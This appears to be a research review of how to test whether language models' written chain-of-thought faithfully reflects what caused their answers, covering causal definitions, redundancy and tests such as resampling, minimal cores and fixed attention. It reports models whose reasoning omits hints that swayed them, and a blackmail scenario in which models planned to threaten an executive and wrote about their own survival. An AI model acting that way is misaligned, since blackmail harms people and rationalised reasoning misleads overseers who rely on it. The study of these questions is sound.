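Halpern's definition separates the two models in the table because it lets us remove the written lines while holding recall as it actually was. Recall was idle in the model that adds, so without the lines that model can't answer 408, and the lines are a cause of its answer. The model that recalls and checks still answers 408 without the lines because its recall was running, so the lines are not a cause there.

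This test needs access to the inside of the network. The researcher has to find the parts that carry out the recall, see whether they ran, and keep them idle while removing the lines. Editing the text can't keep them idle, because removing the lines starts the backup. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that when a model uses a hidden shortcut beside coherent reasoning, researchers can detect it only by looking inside the model. Jia and Mu note that tracing a model's internal circuits can distinguish real computation from rationalisation, but that it takes a lot of work and has been limited to individual examples.

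### Redundancy inside the network

Examining the network's internals raises the same problem. To find the recall route, researchers usually switch off parts of the network and see whether the answer changes, which is another but-for test. Mueller argues that such tests systematically miss causes because redundancy, though rare in everyday life, is very common in neural networks.

The many neurons in a network layer act at the same time, and some are likely to have similar effects. Mueller cites studies that found widespread redundancy in trained networks. Developers can also remove many of a network's connections, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance.

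Suppose two neurons activate a third, whose activity levels off near a maximum. Either neuron alone raises it to, say, 0.95, and the two together raise it to 0.97. Switching off one neuron lowers the activity by only 0.02, so a researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. The two neurons can otherwise have different functions. In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms and another political terms, but both help the model predict the name of a country.

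Preemption also occurs inside networks. Researchers have found "backup heads", components that take over when another is switched off. Mueller writes that switching off single components would reveal the active one but miss its backup. This is true only if the backup compensates incompletely. If it compensates fully, switching off the active component doesn't change the output, so the test misses both.

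The evidence for overdetermination was weaker. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in large language models in the strict sense, where several components act at once and some could be removed without any effect. More often, the components' effects add up, so each makes a measurable contribution. A model that both recalls 408 and derives it might then be slightly more confident than a model that does only one, and removing the written lines would lower the probability of 408 without changing the answer.

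This suggests measuring probabilities instead of counting changed answers. Mueller replies that continuous measures make partial causes easier to handle but don't remove the problem. Researchers usually count a component as a cause only if its effect exceeds some threshold, and redundant components may all fall below it. Ignoring a few missed causes isn't safe either, because a network may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the more redundant kinds would then be missing from every result.

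### Objections to the definition

Halpern acknowledges that we can show that a definition of causation is useful but cannot convincingly prove it right. The results of applying a definition also depend on choices the researcher makes.

One choice is which variables to include, and it can change what counts as a cause. Halpern describes a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match both started, when either would have been enough. If the only variables are the lightning, the match and the fire, then the lightning and the match are each only part of a cause. Suppose we add a variable for whether the match started the fire alone, which it did not. If we hold that variable fixed and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes a cause in its own right.

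Similarly, adding a variable for "recall alone produced the answer" would make the written lines a cause, rather than part of a cause, when both routes run. It would not do so when the answer was settled first, because in that case the internal answer did produce 408 alone. Halpern defends this effect on the grounds that including such a variable means that we care how the fire came about. That is a fair reply for faithfulness, which concerns how the answer came about. But two careful researchers could still choose different variables for the same network and disagree about whether the lines were a cause or only part of one.

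The researcher also has to choose the contrast, meaning which alternatives to X count. The definition requires only that *some* alternative would have changed the outcome. Cox and colleagues found that misleading reasoning could change many answers that stayed the same when they removed the reasoning. If misleading reasoning counts as an alternative, the model's own reasoning was a cause of those answers, even ones the model had settled on beforehand. To avoid this, the researcher has to limit the alternatives in advance, for example to no reasoning at all.

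The definition can also count an action as a cause of a good outcome when the action only counteracted a harm it had led to. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The man survives. If the poison is held fixed, he would have died without the antidote, so the bodyguard's action counts as a cause of his survival. Similarly, a line of reasoning that led a model into a mistake and later helped it recover could count as a cause of the right answer.

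Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already argued that equations alone don't determine what caused what, and proposed adding a theory of what normally happens. In the coffee example, that addition would exclude the scenario in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote, because it is less normal than what actually happened. Applying this to a language model would require a view about which internal states are normal when the written lines are missing, and it isn't obvious where that view would come from.

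Urbaniak and colleagues raise three more practical objections. The verdict is all or nothing, the standard definition assumes that nothing happens by chance, and the search for facts to hold fixed quickly becomes unmanageable, with about a million sets to try for 20 variables. In their tests, the exact search ran out of time at 17 variables, far fewer than a language model has.

Their alternative is a score called probabilistic causal impact, which samples many sets of held facts and averages the results, rather than looking for one set that reveals a dependence. The score also allows for chance, and it ranks Alice's gender above her credit. The method could handle at least 73 variables within an hour. With 89 variables, it still picked out the right causes about 85% of the time. However, sampling can miss a dependence that only a few sets reveal. The method also needs a causal model of the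 system. For a language model, that would mean already knowing which parts of the network recall the answer and which derive it from the text.

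## Redundancy in model reasoning and tests that allow for it

A model that gets 408 from its written lines may have at least three kinds of backup. It may write a missing line again, another line may have the same content, or the model may recall the answer from its weights, the parameters that hold what it learned in training. Researchers rarely have the causal model of the network that Halpern's definition requires to deal with such backups. They use cruder tests, each of which handles some kinds of redundancy better than others.

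### Steps that the model writes again

Bogdan and colleagues call their comparison of rollouts with and without a sentence the sentence's *counterfactual importance*. For a sentence S it is

importance(S) = D[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and p(A) is the distribution of final answers with S in place. The other distribution comes from rollouts that begin with a new sentence T, and ≉ means that T differs from S in meaning. A separate program scores how similar the two sentences are, and T counts as different if the score is below the median for the data.

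One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 takes three binary digits and the other four digits take four each. The model at first counts four for every digit, which gives 20. Across rollouts, accuracy falls from the 6th sentence to the 12th as the model works toward 20. Accuracy then jumps at the 13th, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. Forced answers don't reveal this sentence's importance, presumably because the model has not yet done the conversion.

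The same transcript shows how redundant a long chain can become. After the model reaches 19, it flags the conflict with 20, checks both conversions and works out that leading zeros don't count. By then the chain contains a derivation of 19, a check of that derivation and a separate explanation of why 20 was wrong. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not yet fully handle sentences that have several independent sufficient causes.

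Counterfactual importance rules out a replacement that repeats S, but the model can still write S a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure *resilience*, the number of times they have to remove a sentence's content before it stays away:

1. Resample from the sentence's position.
2. Search the new text for the closest match to the original sentence.
3. If the match is similar enough, add one to the score and resample from the match's position.
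4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough.

The rollouts in which the content never returns give their stricter measure of importance, counterfactual++.

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to the blackmail scenario, using 20 transcripts from each of four models. All kinds of sentence looked about equally important by the ordinary measure. By the stricter one, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out, while sentences about the model's own survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). The survival sentences were also the least resilient, disappearing after one to four rounds. The researchers suggest these sentences are closer to rationalisations than causes.

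The result for plans is less informative than it looks. A large effect is almost guaranteed, because a model that never writes a plan to threaten the executive will seldom threaten him. Another problem is that the stricter measure compares ordinary rollouts with unusual ones. If a model writes "17 × 4 = 68" in nearly every rollout, the few that never contain it probably differ in other ways. Some may reach 408 by another method, which would make the line look unimportant, as could also happen in Yu and colleagues' test.

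Single sentences can also look unimportant because an influence is spread over many of them. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice problems on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, pulled a model towards a wrong answer. For each problem, they chose a reasoning chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first few sentences of the chain into a prompt with no hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with progressively longer openings. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. Removing one sentence from such a chain would change little, even though the sentences together moved the answer.

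### Sets of steps that are enough

A test that removes one line at a time fails when lines are duplicated, so an obvious remedy is to remove several at once. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (Chowdhury and Manocha, 2026) looks for a *minimal core*, the smallest set of steps that, together with the question, leads the model to the same answer as the whole chain. Testing every set is impractical because a chain of 10 steps has 1,024 possible sets, and each further step doubles the number.

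They use greedy elimination instead. Starting from the full chain, they try removing each step and rule out any removal that changes the answer. Of the rest, they make the removal that least reduces the model's confidence in its answer. They repeat this until any further removal would change the answer. A chain of 10 steps needs at most 55 checks.

Across four models and six sets of questions, this pruning cut the average chain from 9.9 steps to 5.3. GPT-5's chains for GSM8K word problems shrank from 9.8 steps to 3.8, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's chains for AIME problems shrank only from 10.2 to 6.7. When Chowdhury and Manocha removed half the steps at random, the models kept their original answers 47% of the time, compared with 79% when the researchers removed steps in the greedy order.

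On average, the final cores led to the original answer in only 86% of cases. This should be 100%, because the procedure removes a step only if the answer stays the same. The models may have answered differently when asked again, or the procedure may have used a looser check than its description implies. Either way, the reported share of removable steps is probably somewhat too high.

A chain can have several cores. Suppose a model can't recall 408 but can add, and it writes:

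- A: 17 × 20 = 340
- B: 17 × 4 = 68
- C: 4 × 17 = 68

Lines A and B together are enough to produce the answer, and so are lines A and C. If either line is removed from one of these pairs, the remaining line is not enough. Line A is in both pairs, and it is the only line whose removal alone from the full reasoning changes the answer.

More generally, if adding a step never makes a sufficient set insufficient, the individually necessary steps are exactly those that appear in every minimal sufficient set, meaning one that would become insufficient if any step were removed. The model can answer without a step that is missing from at least one of these sets, but removing a step that is in all of them leaves no sufficient set. The assumption fails if an added step misleads the model, as "17 × 4 = 58" might.

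Sufficient sets may have no lines in common even when the model needs its reasoning. If the model writes "17 × 24 = 408" as well as the partial products in lines A and B, the full product is one sufficient set and the two partial products are another. The sets don't overlap, so no single line is necessary, although the model would fail if all three were removed. Reporting only the smallest set would make the full product look necessary.

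Listing all the sets also separates duplicate steps from irrelevant ones, because B and C each belong to a set, whereas "17 is a prime number" belongs to none. Removing single lines can't make this distinction. Mackie's account of causes similarly looks for the necessary parts of sufficient conditions. But membership in a set shows only that a line *could* support the answer, since the model may have used B and not C.

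Greedy elimination returns one set per run, so a single run can't show the overlap. In the example, it would delete either B or C, and the remaining one would then look necessary. Chowdhury and Manocha recognise that cores need not be unique and that duplicates get low scores when removed one at a time. Repeating the elimination in different orders would find more of the sets but take several times as much computation.

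Recall causes more trouble, because if the model can answer 408 with no lines, the empty set is sufficient and every line looks removable, even if the model used them all. The greedy procedure can also stop before it reaches the empty set, since a chain with one gap may mislead a model that would have answered correctly with no chain. This may explain why GPT-5 kept almost four steps on school word problems, many of which it could probably answer directly.

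### Dependence within one transcript

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer a much cheaper test called AttriCoT, which needs no new text from the model. They remove one unit at a time, such as a sentence of the question or the reasoning, and keep everything else. A single forward pass over what is left gives the probability that the model assigns to each later sentence as originally written. They then fit a linear model,

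log P(sentence t) ≈ γ + Σ βₛ · [sentence s is present],

where γ is a constant, the bracket is 1 if sentence s is present and 0 if it is not, and βₛ is the importance of sentence s for sentence t.

The scores link each sentence to the ones after it. A researcher might therefore see that the answer depends on "340 + 68 = 408" and that this line depends on the two partial products, even if removing the products would leave the answer unchanged. Lewis's chains of dependence connect a cause to its effect in the same way.

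Wei and colleagues checked the scores by removing the sentences that AttriCoT ranked highest and measuring how much less probable the later text became. They compared AttriCoT with a method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks the model from drawing on a given sentence. On GSM8K, removing the sentences picked by AttriCoT had 3% to 19% more effect than removing those picked by the better version of that method.

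However, a model that adds up separate effects can't represent a case where either of two lines is enough. If two lines duplicate each other, removing only one has no effect, so both get a score of zero. Wei and colleagues also tried a version that removes pairs of units, which could detect duplicates, but it tests only as many random pairs as there are units. A transcript with 100 units has 4,950 pairs, so the chance of testing a particular one is about 2%. This version improved the results by at most about 1%, but it would have missed most duplicates, so the small improvement is weak evidence of how common they are. Wei and colleagues list the linear model and the removal of single units among the method's limitations.

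### How many routes would it take?

Basu and Chakraborty found that removing a step almost never changed GPT-5.4's judgement of a film review. The model may have ignored its steps, or the steps may have supported the answer several times over. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, they argue against redundancy as follows:

1. Suppose that a model has k independent routes to its answer, each sufficient by itself.
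2. Removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of the routes.
3. Step necessity is therefore at most 1/k, so k is at most 1 divided by the necessity.
4. GPT-5.4's necessity was 0.1%, so k would have to be at least 1,000.
5. Nobody needs 1,000 routes to decide whether a review is positive, so redundancy is not the explanation.

The argument goes wrong between lines 3 and 4. A necessity of 0.1% means only that k is at most 1,000, which is compatible with two or three routes. To dismiss redundancy, Basu and Chakraborty need a minimum for k.

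Two routes that share no steps are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because removing a step from one leaves the other to produce the answer. For example, if the reasoning contains both "17 × 24 = 408" and "24 × 17 = 408", removing either line disrupts half the routes but doesn't change the answer. The bound treats the share of routes disrupted as if it were the chance of a different answer.

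If the routes share steps, the bound can be false. Suppose a chain has three lines that every route needs and two alternative last lines, either of which completes it. There are two routes, so the bound on necessity is 0.5. But removing any of the three shared lines makes the model fail, so necessity is 3 out of 5, or 0.6.

The figure of 1,000 would make sense for a model that picks one of k separate routes at random and never switches to another. Removing a step would then change the answer about once in k times. But such a model isn't redundant in the relevant sense, because its other routes don't preserve the answer when the chosen one fails.

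GPT-5.4's chains for film reviews averaged 6.9 steps, and a single step was enough to recover its answer 98.2% of the time. This fits redundancy quite well, because seven steps that each support the answer separately would give almost exactly this pattern. A model that ignored the steps and answered from the review, which stayed in the prompt, would also give this pattern.

Another experiment in the same paper is more useful for separating the two explanations. Basu and Chakraborty wrote some reviews with a single cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Steps that report different cues are not interchangeable, so a model that uses its steps should depend more on each of them when the cues conflict. Step necessity did rise for three models that rarely needed single steps on ordinary reviews:

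| Model | Necessity with a single cue | Necessity with conflicting cues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 28% |
| Claude Opus | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 30% |

This suggests that the three models do use their written steps to some extent, and that redundancy hides this use on easier reviews. The evidence is limited because a mixed review is also a close call, so almost any change to the prompt might change the answer. The experiment did not include GPT-5.4.

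### Redundancy between the text and the weights

Retrieval from memory is harder to test for than duplicate lines because there is no text to remove. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, a 2026 paper in which Yuhui Wang and colleagues found that deliberate reasoning and retrieval compete to determine a reasoning model's answer. Retrieval dominated in distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones.

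The two routes, recall and written reasoning, may also use many of the same internal features. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examines features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons in writing first. Switching these features off had a similarly large effect on the answer in both conditions. Features that were active only during written reasoning contributed almost nothing more. If the two routes do share most of their features, a researcher can't disable recall alone by switching off the features behind direct answers, because that would disable written reasoning too.

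Even a small edit to the text can make a model switch to a different way of reaching its answer. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker et al., 2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, adds three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model writes "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". The researchers changed a number in a line, for example turning "511 + 30" into "611 + 30", and checked whether the model continued with 641 or 541. Across five such steps and 256 problems, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average.

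When Kang and colleagues altered the final sum, which the model only had to copy, the model still gave the original sum about half the time. They infer that in those cases the model had determined the answer independently of its written reasoning. The result doesn't establish this, because the model could have added 541 and 5 again, which were both still in the text.

They also let the model continue writing after an edit and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73.3% of them the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and in 3.3% it followed the error to a wrong answer. In the other 23.3% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. For example, when an edit made it add 500 instead of 100 to 252, it then subtracted 325 and arrived at the correct total of 427.

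To find out whether the edits themselves changed how the model worked, Kang and colleagues controlled its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other addition problems and imposed them on the model while it read an altered line. The results for the second addition in the chain were:

| Attention while the model reads the altered line | Followed the altered number |
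|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to a pattern from other altered problems | 14.7% |
| Fixed to a pattern from unaltered problems | 73.3% |

The model usually followed the edited line when it had to read the line as it normally would, but usually didn't when it could adjust. An ordinary editing test would have greatly underestimated how much the model relies on the unedited line, because the edit triggered the backup, which hid the line's influence.

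Fixing the attention pattern is a rough version of Halpern's method of holding facts at their actual values, because it keeps the model from switching to a route it wasn't using. It is rough because the patterns came from other problems and because freezing attention puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Kang and colleagues chose a step with a large effect, and most other steps showed the effect less clearly.

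Backup heads inside a network make a similar repair. Kang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues of the "Hydra effect", in which disabling one pathway activates others that preserve the model's behaviour. Kang and colleagues distinguish their own finding from this because a wrong digit was enough to cause the switch, without any part of the network being disabled. Interventions can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making something with no ordinary role appear to be a cause. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues showing that this can happen when a change to an internal state activates a dormant pathway.

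Tutek and colleagues (2025) try to deal with recall by changing the model's weights. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, they make a model unlearn a single reasoning step and measure faithfulness from the effect. Suppose a patient's ears ring after chemotherapy, and a model writes "cisplatin damages hearing" before naming cisplatin as the cause. Deleting the sentence may not change the answer, because the model knows the fact anyway. If the model gives a different answer after unlearning the fact, its original answer probably depended on that fact.

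But the changed answer would not show that the *sentence* mattered, because the model could have used the stored fact directly and written the sentence as well. Unlearning therefore tests whether the written reasoning states knowledge that the answer needed, not whether the model used its own text. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, since another fact stored in the model may lead to the same drug. Unlearning may also damage related knowledge. A model that has unlearned 17 × 4 = 68 may fail to reach 408 because it has become worse at multiplication generally, not because it needed that line.

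### Matching the test to the kind of backup

The tests differ in which kinds of backup they can handle:

| Test | Recall | Duplicate steps | Content written again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual importance | No | No | Only in the replacement sentence |
| Importance with the content absent throughout | No | Only later ones | Yes |
| Minimal sufficient sets | No | Yes, if the search finds all the sets | Does not arise if the model must answer at once |
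| AttriCoT | No | Rarely | Does not arise |
| Fixed attention | Partly | In principle | Does not arise if the model must answer at once |
| Unlearning a step | Yes, for that step's content | No | Partly |

The stricter importance measure catches only later duplicates because resampling doesn't change the earlier text. Fixing attention could handle duplicates if the model normally reads just one of them, since it would still have to read that one after the edit. Unlearning makes a model less likely to write the content again, but doesn't stop it from reading the same content elsewhere in the text.

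The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Bogdan and colleagues' transcripts averaged 144 sentences, so running 100 rollouts per sentence takes about 14,400 for one transcript. Measuring resilience adds more, and Macar and colleagues consider their approach better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. Greedy elimination would need up to 10,440 checks for a chain of that length, though each check requires only an answer. AttriCoT needs about one forward pass per unit. Fixing attention and unlearning both require access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models, and unlearning also requires further training for each step.

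Each of these interventions can also change the mechanism it is meant to measure. Resampling probably disturbs it least, because the model continues from its own text, although the stricter version keeps only unusual runs. Deleting lines leaves gaps that a model may detect and repair. Fixing attention prevents one kind of repair but puts the network into an artificial state. Unlearning produces a different model, whose behaviour is evidence about the original only if the rest of the original's knowledge survived.

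Because the tests fail in different ways, a disagreement between them can be informative. Suppose that altering "17 × 4 = 68" rarely changes the answer when the model is free to adjust, but often does when its attention is held to its normal pattern. The model was then probably using the line but could get the answer another way if the line was altered. If the answer stays the same in both conditions, the model more likely either didn't use the line or used it alongside a second route to the answer.

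## Whether faithfulness requires necessity, sufficiency, both or neither

People could disagree about whether a chain of reasoning was faithful even if they knew whether the answer needed it and whether it was enough to produce the answer. Some would require necessity, some sufficiency, some both, and others at least one of the two. Someone could also require neither, and ask only whether the text correctly describes how the model reached its answer.

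### Five cases

These rules disagree about the following cases, in which someone asks a model for 17 × 24:

- *Used, with a backup.* The model adds the products it wrote. It would have recalled 408 without them.
- *Unused but accurate.* It works out 340 and 68 internally, writes them down, and adds the internal values.
- *Unused and invented.* It recalls 408 and writes out a multiplication that it never did.
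- *Counting.* It writes the numbers from 1 to 100 because it needs the extra passes to get 408.
- *Unmentioned hint.* The prompt mentions that a professor got 398. This leads the model to write "17 × 4 = 58" and add its way to 398. It would have given a different answer if it had written nothing.

In the table, necessity compares the text with no text, and sufficiency means that a reader could get the answer by following the steps.

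| Case | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both | Either | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used, with a backup | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unused but accurate | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unused and invented | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Counting | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unmentioned hint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A test that requires both necessity and sufficiency accepts as faithful only the reasoning that leaves out the hint, which is the case a reader would most want to catch. It rejects the reasoning of the model that did add the products it wrote down.

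The argument for necessity is that if a model couldn't reach an answer without the written reasoning, it can't have settled on that answer in advance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) contrasts this argument with the view of Levy and colleagues, who see the text as a stored state of the computation rather than a message to a reader. A stored state can be necessary without being informative to a reader, as in the counting case.

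Whether a model needs its written reasoning also depends heavily on how capable the model is. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines Lanham and colleagues' measure, by which a 13-billion-parameter model looked more faithful than smaller and larger models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. This is probably because the smallest models couldn't make good use of reasoning and the largest could often do without it. Neither reason has much to do with whether the text was an honest account of how the model reached its answer.

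Sufficiency is appealing in practice because a person can check reasoning that leads to the answer. Barez and colleagues consider a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use the explanation to verify the diagnosis, so the explanation is useful even though the model reached the diagnosis another way. But they warn that if the copying goes wrong for an unusual patient, the textbook explanation may hide the error.

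Requiring only one of the two properties avoids penalising a model for having a backup route to its answer, but every case in the table then counts as faithful. The criterion is more useful for identifying suspect reasoning. If the reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for the answer, there is little reason to think it explains the answer.

The ordinary meaning of faithfulness fits best with requiring the text to report accurately how the model reached its answer. A text can do this without affecting the answer, as when one hidden process produces both. But a report can also be accurate by luck. Suppose a model always describes the school method of multiplication because people usually do. Its description is true whenever the model happens to use that method, but nobody could rely on it. A report is trustworthy only if it would have been different had the model worked differently.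 This standard therefore requires the process to affect the text, whereas necessity requires the text to affect the answer.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

The appeal of requiring both properties is that each excludes cases that the other lets in. Necessity excludes the invented multiplication, and sufficiency excludes the counting. Jia and colleagues make the most developed case for a conjunction, and they add a third property, completeness. With P for the prompt, C for the written reasoning and A for the answer, they require:

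- *Sufficiency:* H(A | C) is low.
- *Completeness:* I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- *Necessity:* A depends causally on C, so that altering the reasoning changes the answer.

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. H(A | C) is one bit if the reasoning leaves 408 and 398 equally likely, and zero if it leaves only 408. I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the prompt reduces the uncertainty left after the reasoning. If the prompt settles the choice between 408 and 398, it supplies the missing bit, and the reasoning is incomplete. Completeness expresses the screening off described earlier as a quantity.

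Jia and colleagues call sufficiency, necessity and completeness logically independent. Reasoning can be sufficient without being necessary, because it can contain the answer without causing it. It can be necessary but incomplete, because it can omit something in the prompt that affected the answer. If a model answers at random, its reasoning is trivially complete, because nothing predicts the answer and so the prompt adds nothing once the reasoning is given.

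None of these examples is sufficient but incomplete, and strictly there can't be one. By definition,

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C),

and entropy is never negative, so the prompt can't remove more uncertainty than the reasoning left. Reasoning that fully determines the answer is automatically complete. The two properties come apart in practice because Jia and colleagues measure them with different models. For sufficiency, they have an outside model read the reasoning and measure how uncertain it is about the answer. That model may be sure of 408 when the original model, swayed by a hint in the prompt, answered 398. The reasoning then looks sufficient, although it leads to an answer the model did not give.

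### Measuring the three properties

For completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues use two kinds of measure. One kind hides part of the text from the answer's tokens and calculates how far the distribution of answers shifts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D:

- completeness: D[p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)], which should be small
- necessity: D[p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)], which should be large.

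The other kind uses gradients to calculate how strongly a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the model's loss on its answer. It then calculates the prompt's and the reasoning's shares of the total sensitivity. If the sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the reasoning and 2 for the answer's own tokens, the prompt's share is 0.2 and the reasoning's is 0.6. A low prompt share indicates completeness, and a high reasoning share indicates necessity.

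The measures were validated on Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, which answered hinted versions of GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For the cases where the hint changed the answer, four other models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen and 54.3% for DeepSeek, so a good measure should rank Qwen as more faithful.

The entropy and gradient measures ranked the two models in the expected order, but the masking measure of necessity ranked them in reverse, and the difference was statistically significant. Jia and colleagues attribute this to an unexplained bias in the measure. Redundancy is a likely source of the bias. The hint was still in the prompt when they hid the reasoning, so a model could follow it directly and give the same answer. Qwen's reasoning would then look unnecessary even if Qwen had discussed the hint in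 its reasoning and based its answer on that discussion.

The masking measure of completeness has a different weakness. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the measure varies erratically with the little remaining uncertainty. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on gradients.

Two models are few for a validation, since a random ordering of them would be right half the time. The gradient measures also overlap, so they can hardly test two independent properties. Both are shares of one total, and if the share of the answer's own tokens stays the same, the reasoning's share rises whenever the prompt's share falls. And a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which may differ greatly from the effect of removing the reasoning, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they call it a local estimate.

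*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* also tests for both necessity and sufficiency, but in the internal features that direct answers and written reasoning share. Removing these features lowered the probability of the answer, and restoring only them after erasing the internal state brought back 105% of the original probability on average. The features pass both tests, but they might represent the subject of the question, which a model needs however it reaches the answer. The result therefore does not show that the model used its written steps.

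### What hinted questions reveal

Researchers have mostly studied omissions by adding hints to prompts. According to Barez and colleagues, Chen and colleagues put an answer into the prompt and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also tested what the reasoning did when it did not mention a hint. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards an answer the model had not originally chosen. The hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, a piece of metadata, or black squares that marked it. When the models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of their chains of thought did not mention the hint.

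Zaman and Srivastava then replaced these chains, which did not mention the hint, with three dots. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. By the standard of necessity, those answers depended on the written reasoning even though it left out the hint.

They also tested whether such reasoning could carry the hint's influence by itself. Let q be the question, q* the question with the hint, c and c* the chains the model wrote for each, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Then

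direct effect = average of p(q*, c) − p(q, c)

indirect effect = average of p(q, c*) − p(q, c).

The indirect effect measures how the reasoning a model wrote with the hint affects its answer to the question without the hint. When the hint was the professor's remark, this effect was clearly different from zero for every small model and every set of questions. This is partial sufficiency, because the reasoning affected the answer even without the hint in the question. In several cases the indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

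So reasoning can pass tests of both kinds and still omit what influenced the answer. Jia and colleagues' completeness does not rule this out. When the professor's 398 leads the model to write "17 × 4 = 58", the hint may affect the answer only through that line. If it does, the prompt gives no further information about the answer once the line is given, so I(P; A | C) is zero. Screening off guarantees that the hint's influence passed through the text, even if the text never mentions the hint.

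Zaman and Srivastava would call this reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any explanation in words has to compress what happened in the network. To support this, they sampled many chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's remark, this chance was close to 90% with 16 chains. It stayed below 50% for the two other models, and extra chains made little difference for the metadata and the black squares.

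This is some evidence that the model can mention the professor but often doesn't, though it is little help to a reader who has only one chain. The counts are also rough, because the model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31% against human labels. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the tests with dots and with unlearned steps on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

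They were responding partly to the first version of *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), by Barez and colleagues. In a later version, Barez and colleagues cite the warning that tests of whether a model mentions a hint can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

### Four requirements

Barez and colleagues set out four requirements of their own, which overlap only partly with necessity and sufficiency:

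| Requirement | What it demands | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step, for example to its opposite, changes the answer | Necessity of a single step, with a corrupted step as the contrast |
| Causal dependence | The steps are the real reasons for the answer | Necessity of the whole chain, or actual causation |
| Completeness | The reasoning discloses every critical cause of the answer | Stronger than screening off |
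| Soundness | The steps follow proper standards, such as logic | Correctness of the reasoning |

Their completeness would catch the professor's hint, because it requires disclosure.

Sufficiency is not on the list. It would mostly follow from completeness and soundness, since a reader who has all the important factors and a valid argument from them should be able to reach the answer. The paper's abstract does call written reasoning neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, but this means that people might understand a model without its written reasoning, or have that reasoning and still not understand the model.

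Soundness fits awkwardly among the four requirements. Barez and colleagues write that it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but they also call the four jointly necessary. If a model writes "17 × 4 = 58" and answers 398 because of it, the line is a mistake but also the best available account of the answer. If soundness were strictly required, that mistake would make the account unfaithful.

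Redundancy is a familiar problem for causal relevance as a requirement for faithfulness. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model reasoning about √144 still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", because it reaches the answer another way. They count the step as failing the requirement, although the model may have used it before the deletion.

They treat some failures as worse than others. They call reasoning that rationalises a biased answer "actively misleading". If a model corrects an error without saying so, its answer is still right, though its written reasoning may be wrong. If the model also used a hidden shortcut, they describe its reasoning as "lossy, not false", and useful once someone has validated it. Their view is fairly close to that of Zaman and Srivastava, who also want to distinguish omissions from errors.

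### Different purposes

A patient who asks why a model recommended surgery wants to know what produced that recommendation. For this purpose, the written reasoning should be an accurate report that includes any decisive factor, such as a hint in the referral letter. The reasoning need not be necessary or sufficient for the recommendation, because the patient isn't asking about a backup process that would have given the same recommendation but never ran, or about an argument that could have supported surgery but didn't.

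This is also the hardest purpose to serve with tests that change the text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves. One reason is that the tests assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Another is that the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single run isn't definitive. Repeating the test gives a more reliable average, but it doesn't resolve the patient's question about one particular run.

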